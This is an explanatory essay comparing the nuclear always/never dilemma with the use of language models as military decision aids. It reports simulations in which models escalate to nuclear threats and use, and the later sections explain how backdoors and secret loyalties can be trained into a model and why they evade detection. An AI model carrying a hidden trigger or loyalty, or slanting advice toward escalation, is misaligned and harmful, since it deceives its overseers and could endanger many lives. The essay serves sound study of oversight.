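# The always/never problem when language models advise military commanders

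## The always/never problem in nuclear command

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when it properly orders their use and never to work otherwise, but many of the measures that serve one aim weaken the other. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named this the always/never dilemma. He described it in the early 1990s in his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) and in an article on newer nuclear states, *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, and again before the US Senate in 2017.

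Armed forces now face a related problem with language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can read reports, answer questions and draft plans. A commander may use one as a decision aid, which informs or recommends but does not give the order. The commander needs the model to work in a crisis and not to do something quite different when an unforeseen condition arises. Nuclear commanders have struggled with a similar problem for about eighty years, and enough of the record is public to learn from.

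In the United States, only the President may order the use of nuclear weapons. The order travels through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that relay warnings and orders to nuclear forces. Satellites and radars watch for missile launches. Command posts on the ground and in aircraft connect the President with advisers and with the forces, and satellite links, radios and land lines carry the order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems, which must work before, during and after an attack on the country. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes NC3 as still operating under a strict always/never requirement. Crews must be able to carry out a presidential order in any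 conditions, and no weapon may launch or detonate by accident or without that order.

### Why "always" and why "never"

The "always" requirement comes from deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his written testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Feaver (2017) explained that if an adversary believes a massive or cleverly designed first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a powerful reason to strike first, and to do so early in a crisis. A failure on the "always" side can therefore bring on the war that the weapons were there to prevent.

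The organisation that commands nuclear weapons is more vulnerable than the weapons themselves. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that either superpower could incapacitate the other's command system with 1% to 5% of the warheads then in existence, and that 1% would probably be enough. A fairly large number of individual weapons would survive the attack, but nobody could direct them coherently. This is why the United States spends heavily on robust communications and trains every level of command to offer the President workable options under the worst conditions.

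The case for "never" rests on how much harm a single failure could do. Most large technical systems tolerate a low rate of error because people can repair the damage and try again. Feaver gave two reasons why nuclear command cannot. One detonation would have enormous consequences in itself, and it might also start a spiral of escalation that threatens civilisation. The Department of Defense (2014) sets formal standards for its weapon systems in a manual that requires positive measures to prevent a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident, deliberate arming or launch without a proper order, and inadvertent arming or launch.

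These standards do not prevent a President from ordering a launch because of a false warning. The order would be genuine, so it would pass every lock and check that tests whether an order is genuine. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) points to this danger in the American ability to launch while under attack. The time pressure is so intense that a President might fail to respond to a real attack, or might respond to one that is not happening.

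False warnings occur. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the printed record of the hearing at which Feaver testified, includes a list of close calls from the Union of Concerned Scientists. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, showed a large Soviet attack. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bombers prepared to take off, and the President's airborne command post left the ground without the President. After six minutes satellites had still not confirmed the attack, and officials decided that no immediate action was necessary. A technician had put a training tape with an attack scenario into a working computer. The fault was in the information going to the people with authority to launch, not in the authority itself, and a decision aid also supplies information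 to those people.

### Positive control, negative control and ways of failing

Specialists use the term "positive control" for measures that make authorised use succeed, such as protected communications, spare command posts and constant exercises. Measures that prevent unauthorised or accidental use are called "negative control". Steinbruner noted that this second term came from outside observers and was not standard military usage, though it has since become common in the academic literature.

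Feaver's testimony gives several examples of negative control. American warheads contain sensors that inhibit detonation unless the weapon goes through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude changes of its intended use, so a bomb dropped on a runway stays inert. Launch crews check codes that show whether an order comes from the national command authority. Some weapons carried permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

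Reliability and safety also require different engineering. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* defines reliability as the probability that a weapon performs as its designers or the military intended. Safety concerns how things fail, so it relies mostly on passive features, which must work in an accident whether or not anyone is there to intervene.

A system fails safe if it breaks down without causing harm, and fails impotent if the breakdown also prevents legitimate use. The physical event may be the same in both cases. A weapon has failed safe if a sensing device keeps its warhead inert after a plane crash, but it has failed impotent if a faulty device of the same type keeps the warhead inert over its target in a war. An engineer who designs a warhead to stay inert by default after any fault gets both results. Feaver warned the senators that design features pushing the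 system from failing safe towards failing impotent could undermine deterrence.

Measures that help meet the "always" requirement can also weaken the "never" requirement. Predelegation, which authorizes subordinates in advance to act under stated conditions, may defeat an enemy's plan to destroy the leadership in a first strike. But it also raises the risk that an officer will use a weapon without authority or out of confusion during a battle.

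The Soviet Union is the best-known case of a state whose safeguard against rash use weakened the "always" side. Brendan Rittenhouse Green recounts in War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that Soviet practice required several people to authorise a launch. When the CIA learned of this in 1977, the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told President Carter that retaliation was probably a three-man decision, and that the Soviet Union might find it very hard to launch while under attack unless the three stayed constantly in touch. Soviet officers also worried about whether their command system would survive. Part of the weakness was technical, but the need for several authorisations made it worse, and the state compensated by buying large reserves of weapons and early warning equipment. The safeguard also strengthened the General Staff's case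 as it pressed for more ability to launch on warning alone.

Green uses this history to argue against giving other American officials a veto over the President. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) are less worried. In *Pressing the Button*, they compared the nine nuclear-armed states and found no evidence that adversaries regard states that decide collectively as less credible than states where one leader decides. Brzezinski's memo is at least one example of an adversary taking note. Still, the two findings are compatible, because a slower procedure can make retaliation harder to carry out without making a state look weak. How much a given safeguard weakens deterrence remains a matter of judgement.

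States also differ in how they divide control between the centre and the field. Under assertive command, political leaders keep central control of the weapons, which favours "never". Under delegative command, lower-ranking commanders have both the authority and the ability to use them, which favours "always". Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, traces these ideal types to Feaver and to Scott Sagan, another scholar of nuclear organisations. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, explains that an assertive force that loses touch with its leaders fails safe, because nobody can fire, while a delegative force fails deadly, because whoever holds the weapons can still use them. British missile submarines, for instance, carry everything the crew would need for a launch, while China appears to hold back the ability to launch until very late in a conflict. Both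 Narang and Arceneaux think the two types are too static, because every state must hand over the ability to fire at some point if its weapons are to be of any use, and states really differ in when they do so.

Feaver later added a third demand. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, he and Geers describe a trilemma: always, never, and a degree of civilian control far beyond what governments expect for ordinary weapons. Civilian control matters because a military force could be reliable and safe and still answer to the wrong people. In their account, the American system grew out of a continuing series of compromises among the three.

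### Locks, rules and people

Feaver's testimony divides a command system into three layers. Hardware is the technology, such as a PAL that blocks the firing mechanism. Software, as Feaver uses the word, means the rules and procedures that govern the hardware, including who holds the PAL codes and who may release them. Wetware is the human element, which includes the reliability of the people who enforce the rules and the relations between civilian leaders and the military in which the other two layers operate. He says that wetware trumps software, which in turn trumps hardware.

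Part of his evidence comes from past reviews of the system. Some found faults in the hardware, such as gaps in communications that newer equipment could close. More often, they found that people had interpreted a rule with unintended effects, or that organisations had quietly worked around a cumbersome procedure without their superiors properly understanding what had changed. A stronger lock fixes neither problem, and may give people another reason to look for a way round it.

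He also asked the senators to consider whether the President would understand the options and weigh the consequences, whether advisers would reach the President in time and influence the decision, and whether officers would recognise an authentic order as also legal, given how deeply the military trains its members to refuse illegal orders. These questions would decide the outcome, and no equipment can settle them. Feaver pointed out that engineers could have built a launch system with no people in it decades ago, but every generation of leaders has thought the idea extremely foolhardy. General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, likewise told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that human beings control the system and nothing in it happens automatically.

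In a Soviet incident of September 1983, from the same list of close calls, the duty officer's judgment conflicted with his equipment and procedures. An early warning satellite indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The satellite appeared to be working properly, and the procedures would have led the officer to report an incoming attack. He had minutes to decide. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles and, relying partly on instinct, told his superiors that the alarm was false before he knew that it was. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had set off the alarm.

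One officer's good judgement does not prove that people are the safest part of the system, since a technician loaded the tape that caused the 1979 false alarm. Feaver made the more limited claim that people bring risks into the system but also provide the only chance of noticing a risk that nobody planned for. He therefore concluded that the best reforms give people more time to deliberate and assess without leaving the arsenal unusable.

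### The trade-off in numbers

A simple model shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose that an order to release a weapon must pass *n* safeguards. Each safeguard wrongly blocks a legitimate order with probability *a* and wrongly passes an illegitimate one with probability *b*.

When the safeguards are in series, an order goes through only if every one of them passes it. A legitimate order passes a single safeguard with probability 1 − *a*, and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*. The system therefore blocks legitimate orders with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*, which grows with each added safeguard. The probability that an illegitimate order passes every safeguard is *b*^*n*, which shrinks very quickly as safeguards are added.

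Now let any one safeguard suffice to release the weapon. The formulas change places. The system blocks a legitimate order only if all the safeguards wrongly block it, with probability *a*^*n*, and an illegitimate order succeeds if it fools at least one of them, with probability 1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*. With *a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.05 and three safeguards, the results are these:

| Arrangement | Legitimate orders blocked | Illegitimate orders passed |
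|---|---|---|
| One safeguard alone | 2% | 5% |
| Three, and all must pass the order | 5.9% | 0.0125% |
| Three, and any one suffices | 0.0008% | 14.3% |
| Three, and any two suffice | 0.12% | 0.73% |

The second and third rows use the same three safeguards and differ only in the rule for combining them, but that difference changes the risk of an illegitimate release by a factor of more than a thousand. If the system receives five illegitimate orders over its life, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 54% in the third row, compared with roughly 0.06% for the series arrangement.

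The two-out-of-three rule in the last row beats the single safeguard in both columns, but it needs two more safeguards. On these figures, Arceneaux goes too far in reading the founding studies as showing that any effort to guarantee an arsenal's reliability undermines its protection against misuse. Feaver said only that measures for one side *can* compromise the other, and he credited earlier leaders with improvements that did not make the dilemma worse. Once the three safeguards are in place, though, choosing among the last three rows involves a trade-off, because none of them is best in both columns.

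These calculations all assume that the safeguards fail independently, but often they will not. Three checks that rely on one list of codes will all pass an order from a thief who has stolen the list. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for a shared reason. If just 1 in 100 illegitimate orders can get past all three safeguards this way, the series arrangement lets through about 1% of them, some eighty times the figure in the table.

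The values of *a* and *b* are not fixed either. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which his institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, on how the armed services should measure something close to the "always" side. They must estimate the probability that crews receive a valid order and take every action needed to commit a weapon. The estimate covers the period from transmission to release, including authentication and work with PAL codes, so each of these negative controls adds a step that can go wrong. For the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, the instruction grades 99% connectivity as green and anything below 96% as red.

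Hayes objects that planners leave out the services' estimate when they calculate the probability that a warhead will arrive on target. If a missile works with probability 0.90 and its crew receives and acts on the order with probability 0.85, the combined probability is 0.765, but planners would use 0.90. Their calculation also assumes a valid order, so it has no term for *b*.

His deeper doubt comes from Ashton Carter, who argued in 1987 that a single figure for connectivity means little, because aircraft move out of range, batteries run down and explosions disturb the atmosphere as an attack unfolds. In the model, this means *a* is small in peacetime but may be large in war. If it rises from 0.02 to 0.20, three safeguards in series block 49% of legitimate orders, compared with 0.8% if any one safeguard suffices. Safeguards in series can therefore seem prudent in peacetime and fail impotent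 under attack. The alternative would hold up better under attack, but it lets through 14.3% of illegitimate orders even in peacetime.

### A balance without a final setting

Feaver described the history of nuclear command as a long debate over the proper balance, with occasional discoveries that the risks on one side were greater than anyone had understood. He saw no single optimal solution, because the right balance depends on the international situation and on technology, both of which change. He advised the Senate that nobody should ever act as if the problem had been "solved", and that governments have to manage it continually and adjust the balance as conditions change. Lewis and Tertrais likewise say that governments must regularly reassess the balance they have struck. Technology is now changing again. Hayes notes that leaders of Strategic Command want artificial intelligence in NC3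 while promising that humans will stay in control, and that the measures in the 2020 instruction do not address the ways in which such software fails.

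## Where language models enter military decisions

A language model produces text by predicting one token, or short piece of text, at a time. It splits the text it receives into tokens, then uses its weights, the numbers learned in training, to score every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers set the weights by training the model on a very large body of writing, then adjust them so that it follows instructions and declines some harmful requests. The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in service, but the prompt changes from one question to the next. The prompt is everything the model receives, including the user's question, standing instructions from whoever deployed the model and often documents from a search.

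Language models usually choose tokens partly by chance. If the possible tokens have scores *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, the model picks token *i* with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks them about 73% and 27% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and close to zero the model almost always picks the token with the higher score. One early token, such as "hostile" instead of "unidentified", can change the rest of the response, so a commander who asks the same question twice may get two different recommendations.

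### One decision from sensor to order

Suppose a patrol aircraft detects radar signals from an unidentified ship near a disputed strait. The operator's report gives a time, a bearing and a probable type of radar. Other software, such as image recognition, may already have helped classify the ship, but a language model has little role at this point.

By morning the regional headquarters has forty reports, and an officer asks a model to condense them into a page. Every sentence on the page is true, but it omits a report that the same aircraft had mistaken a fishing boat for a warship the day before. An intelligence officer then asks for an assessment. The model's assessment is that the ships are "probably" preparing a blockade, though the forty reports fit an exercise equally well. When planners ask for options, the model proposes shadowing the ships, firing warning shots or boarding one of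 them, but not calling the other navy. It compares the options for speed and risk and recommends warning shots. The commander reads the page, the assessment and the comparison, and gives the order.

A human made that decision through the proper chain of command. The commander could have rejected the recommendation, because it came with reasons that an experienced officer could dispute. The report's omission is harder to challenge, because nothing in the later documents points to the missing report. To find it, someone would have to go back to the forty originals, which the model was meant to make unnecessary.

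### Where models already work

Defence organisations use language models. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that US federal agencies were piloting such tools and that some had approved models tailored for government. He also mentioned the use of language models for problem scoping and mission analysis, which are early steps in military planning. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies image recognition to surveillance footage. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic was about limits on military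 use of the company's model, Claude.

None of this establishes how often a model's text reaches someone with authority to use force, or how much it changes the decision. Contracts and access show that the tools are available, but they are much weaker evidence of the later steps in the example, where a model ranks options for a commander.

The US military has announced plans for further uses. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making" (ML is machine learning). He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability.

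Whether language models are used inside NC3 itself is still speculation. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into those systems or into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Cotton's testimony seems to be in tension with that finding, since Strategic Command commands the nuclear forces, but whether the two conflict depends largely on what counts as "directly". Shanahan expected AI to enter NC3 within about a decade and thought it highly likely that armed forces would eventually adopt AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. His account is now more than a year old, and public evidence would probably lag behind any classified system.

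### Tools outside the nuclear system

Shanahan considers automated launch a well-understood danger that is relatively simple to prohibit. He worries more about false confidence in the information that reaches leaders before they decide.

He starts from American doctrine, which distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the exercise of presidential authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. NC2 has five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. Monitoring covers possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and significant events anywhere in the world, so it draws on many sensors and reports not designed for nuclear purposes. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military networks feed into them or could.

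A language model's analysis of a conventional problem can end up informing nuclear decisions. For example, an officer might use a model to study an adversary's troop movements. Another office cites the result in a regional assessment, and a nuclear planner reads the assessment with no note that a model wrote part of it. Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI is shaping their understanding of events. Time pressure and people's tendency to trust machines too much make it less likely that anyone will check.

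Human staff have always summarised selectively, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may differ little from those of earlier times. But many offices can use the same model, which creates a risk of common-cause failure. Suppose five analysts each have a 10% chance of misreading an ambiguous report. If they err independently, all five will misread it in one case in 100,000. If they all rely on one model that misreads such reports 10% of the time, all five will be wrong in one case in ten, and the nuclear planner will see five assessments that appear to confirm one another.

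Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options. He also calls for studies of how AI in conventional systems might influence nuclear decisions, including the most likely and the most dangerous ways this could happen. Disclosure takes little effort, but the label has to stay attached each time an office copies a paragraph into a new document. He does not want to stop the use of AI, and he expects it to be highly valuable in areas such as warhead safety, where he sees little risk.

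### What the rules on human control cover

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It lists three protections: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a President's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action. A President could give a genuine order based on a model's faulty assessment without breaching any of these protections.

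The best-known international commitment has a similar gap. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Shanahan calls the consensus encouraging but nonbinding. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions.

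In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, went further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the agreement on television after the talks. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would cover a decision to fire warning shots at a ship, but the second might not. Both extend beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than the "control" of 2024, since a person who glances at a recommendation and approves it has been involved.

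The report carried by AsiaOne quotes Bessent's remarks in the interview but no written text of the agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, published its own account of the meeting in Russian. *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xi's appeal is general and does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

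China and the United States had taken a more practical step in September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they had agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel could help after a model misleads someone, if that person finds out in time.

Diplomats have already drafted wording that comes closer to covering advice. Shanahan points to a 2022 working paper for the United Nations in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover summaries and assessments as well as the launch, although the paper does not mention AI. An early draft of the US State Department's political declaration on military AI contained similar language,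 but the published version omitted it and does not mention nuclear weapons.

None of these texts, even the 2022 wording, specifies how much of the underlying evidence a person must see, how much time they must have, or whether they must know that a model produced the advice. An officer who edits a model's summary, for example, has some control over it but may not know what the model left out.

### "Always" and "never" for an adviser

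For a decision aid that only gives advice, the "always" side of the always/never dilemma means that sound advice is available whenever authorised staff need it. Sound advice uses the available evidence, answers the question that staff asked and makes its uncertainty plain. A model can fail this requirement because the network is down, it refuses a legitimate question about weapons, or its answer is poor.

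"Never" means that a model's advice must not change because of a trigger that its users do not know about, as it could if the model had a backdoor. The advice must also not favour anyone outside the proper chain of command, whether a foreign intelligence service, the developer or a faction within the armed forces.

The part of the rule about hidden conditions can be written more exactly. Let *s* stand for the facts of the situation together with the staff's legitimate instructions, *c* for some feature of the prompt that has no bearing on them, such as a code word or the choice between two synonyms, and *A* for the advice. The requirement is that

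P(*A* | *s*, *c*) = P(*A* | *s*) for every such *c*.

A model whose answers vary by chance can still satisfy the condition, as long as the irrelevant feature doesn't change the odds of each answer. It is hard to decide which features are irrelevant. The date has no bearing on most questions, but it matters if a ceasefire expires that day. The equation would also miss a secret loyalty that slants every answer in the same direction, because changing *c* would not reveal it. To detect that loyalty, users would need to compare the answers with some other standard of sound advice.

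An unintended mistake violates the "always" requirement. If a model misreads ambiguous radar data in the same way for everyone, its advice is unsound but serves nobody's hidden purpose. Such a mistake may do as much damage as sabotage, but the remedies differ because ordinary testing and retraining can reduce mistakes that nobody is trying to conceal.

The two aims conflict much as they do in nuclear command. A developer might train a model to refuse whenever a prompt looks irregular, which would block some triggers and some intruders. But wartime prompts will often look irregular, because staff will write in haste, use unfamiliar code names and ask about attacks that no exercise covered. If the model refuses these prompts, it fails safe, as "never" requires, but it also fails impotent, because the commander doesn't get the help they need.

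The comparison with a weapon is imperfect in several ways. Guards can count warheads and lock them away, but anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them without removing the original. Every copy has the same faults, including any backdoor. Developers also replace their models often, sometimes after a few months, and test results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

Armed forces hope never to use a nuclear weapon, whereas staff may consult a model hundreds of times a day. Daily use gives them far more evidence of its normal behaviour than anyone has of a warhead's behaviour in war. It also leads them to rely on the model and gives an attacker many more chances to influence it through the documents it processes.

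The largest difference is that a weapon does harm physically, while a language model advising a commander does harm by persuading someone. That person can refuse the advice, whereas nobody can refuse once a warhead detonates. But an unauthorised detonation would be impossible to miss, and a model's breach of "never" could go unnoticed permanently, because commanders who followed bad advice may blame the result on an honest error or the enemy's skill.

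### How models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have studied models as military advisers mainly by placing them in invented crises. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had one language model play all eight nations in a simulated world, and repeated this with five different models. Over 14 simulated days, the nations chose among 27 actions, ranging from waiting and negotiation to nuclear attack. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases these races ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

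Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested consistency instead, by letting models answer in their own words and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. Rewording the prompt changed the models' decisions, and so did rerunning the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices shifted with the scenario. All these experiments used models that developers have long since replaced.

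Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran much longer games at King's College London. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The available actions ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and the models saw them only as verbal descriptions, with no numbers to show which was more extreme. In a few cases the software imitated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and told only the side whose action had been replaced.

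At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game. Claude crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulated accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

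Deadlines produced the result most relevant to hidden conditional behaviour. In games with no time limit, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its appearances and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of its matches. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale with a maximum of 1,000. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted this behaviour, but a tester who had used only the open-ended games would have called the model passive and badly misjudged how it would act in a crisis with a time limit.

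Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story. The sample is also small. Each model made 14 appearances, 12 against its rivals and two in a single game against itself, so one appearance shifts a percentage by about seven points. The scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of tactical weapons, so a model could apparently cross the "tactical use" threshold with a threat alone. The models were also playing leaders who could win. Escalation may be a good move in such a game, so choosing it there does not establish what the same model would recommend to a commander who asked for advice.

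The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues comes closer to advice. It was a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

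Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of these responses, and Claude never did. Threats were much more common. The combined rate for nuclear threats and nuclear use ran from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The rate also depended heavily on which country the models were advising. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

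The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | Escalation prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
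| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Gemini answered most consistently, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek's high rate is due in large part to inconsistency, since 78% of its recommendations of nuclear use came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

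These figures probably overstate how erratic a model would be in service. The researchers set the temperature to 1 and shuffled the order of the options on every run, so the five runs were not strictly identical. They checked whether the models favoured particular positions in the list and found only small effects in the escalation scenarios. A military user could lower the temperature, which would remove some of the chance variation but not the sensitivity to wording.

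Multiple choice is also a narrow test of advice. The options left out steps such as consulting allies, signalling privately or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions to them. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether 43% agreement is lower than a group of generals would reach. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a ranking of models for nuclear decision support, and adds that good evaluation practice would not by itself show that a model is ready for such work.

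The two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of similar systems. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both, crossed the tactical threshold in most of its appearances in Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in the benchmark. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Still, the gap suggests that the results of a crisis simulation depend heavily on its design, including the role the model is given, how long the crisis lasts and what counts as success. Neither study measured how human commanders respond to the advice. Jensen and colleagues also point out that a working system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the bare models they tested.

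### Why a planted change would be hard to notice

If a model gave the same answer every time, an unexpected recommendation would be a warning sign. With a model whose answers already vary, it may mean very little. Suppose an officer thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a model carries a backdoor that makes it recommend a nuclear threat in the present situation, and the model then recommends one. If a clean model would do so with probability *f*, the chance that the backdoor exists becomes

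0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × *f*).

If *f* is 0.1%, the officer's suspicion should rise to about 50%. If *f* is 20%, roughly how often DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats in the benchmark, suspicion should rise to only about 0.5%. The same evidence is weaker in the second case because the model often makes such recommendations in ordinary use.

Asking again has limited value because clean models also answer some questions the same way every time. If a clean model had an independent 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time it was asked, five such recommendations in a row would raise the probability of a backdoor to about 76%. But if a clean model would recommend a threat every time for even 5% of prompts, five in a row would leave the probability at no more than about 2%.

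Harmless differences in wording can also shift a model's answers about as far as a careful saboteur might want. Jensen and colleagues found that a few sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points and GPT's by 4.2. They also cite a study by Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The language of reasoning should have no bearing on whether to use a nuclear weapon, so this difference breaks the condition P(*A* | *s*, *c*) = P(*A* | *s*), apparently without anyone intending it. An investigator who found that a certain phrase made a model slightly more aggressive would therefore have trouble telling sabotage from an ordinary quirk of training.

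Careful measurement can still find small effects in noisy answers. With tens of thousands of responses from each model, the benchmark detected a shift of about four points in GPT's recommendations. But the researchers wrote the extra sentences themselves, so they could compare prompts with and without them. Someone looking for a backdoor can't make that comparison, because they don't know which words to add or remove.

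## How a model can carry a hidden conditional behaviour

A language model routinely learns to behave differently under different conditions. It answers in French when the question is in French, and it writes more formally when someone asks for a legal letter. It learns these rules from training examples, without anyone writing them down. During training, a program shows the model a prompt with its answer, measures how much probability the model gave that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The goal is to find weights *θ* that minimize the sum of −log P_*θ*(answer | prompt) over all the examples. If a thousand examples pair a certain code word with a strange answer, the model can shrink those thousand terms by giving the strange answer whenever the code word appears, and keep the other terms small by behaving normally the rest of the time. The procedure does not distinguish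 a useful condition from a planted one.

In an ordinary program, the same condition would be a line of code, such as an instruction to act differently if the year is 2024, and a reviewer could search for it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that testing works reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace its explicit rules. A neural network has no such rules. Its behaviour comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers, called weights, acting together, and the weights that produce the response to a code word usually also help with grammar, geography and much else. An inspector with all the weights can run the model on any prompt and record every intermediate calculation, but still has to guess which prompt to try.

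### Four origins

Advice that changes under some condition can have several origins, and the right response depends on which one it is.

| Origin | Who caused it | Who knows about it | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | An attacker | The attacker | A particular trigger |
| Secret loyalty | An attacker | The attacker | Many situations that affect the interests of the person or group served |
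| Unplanned fault | Nobody on purpose | Often nobody | A feature that recalls part of the training data |
| Declared restriction | The developer | The developer and the customer | A request that the published terms rule out |

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat a secret loyalty as more sophisticated than a backdoor. A backdoored model only has to recognise a phrase, while a secretly loyal one has to work out what would help its hidden master in situations nobody foresaw. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to do this well, but might soon acquire them.

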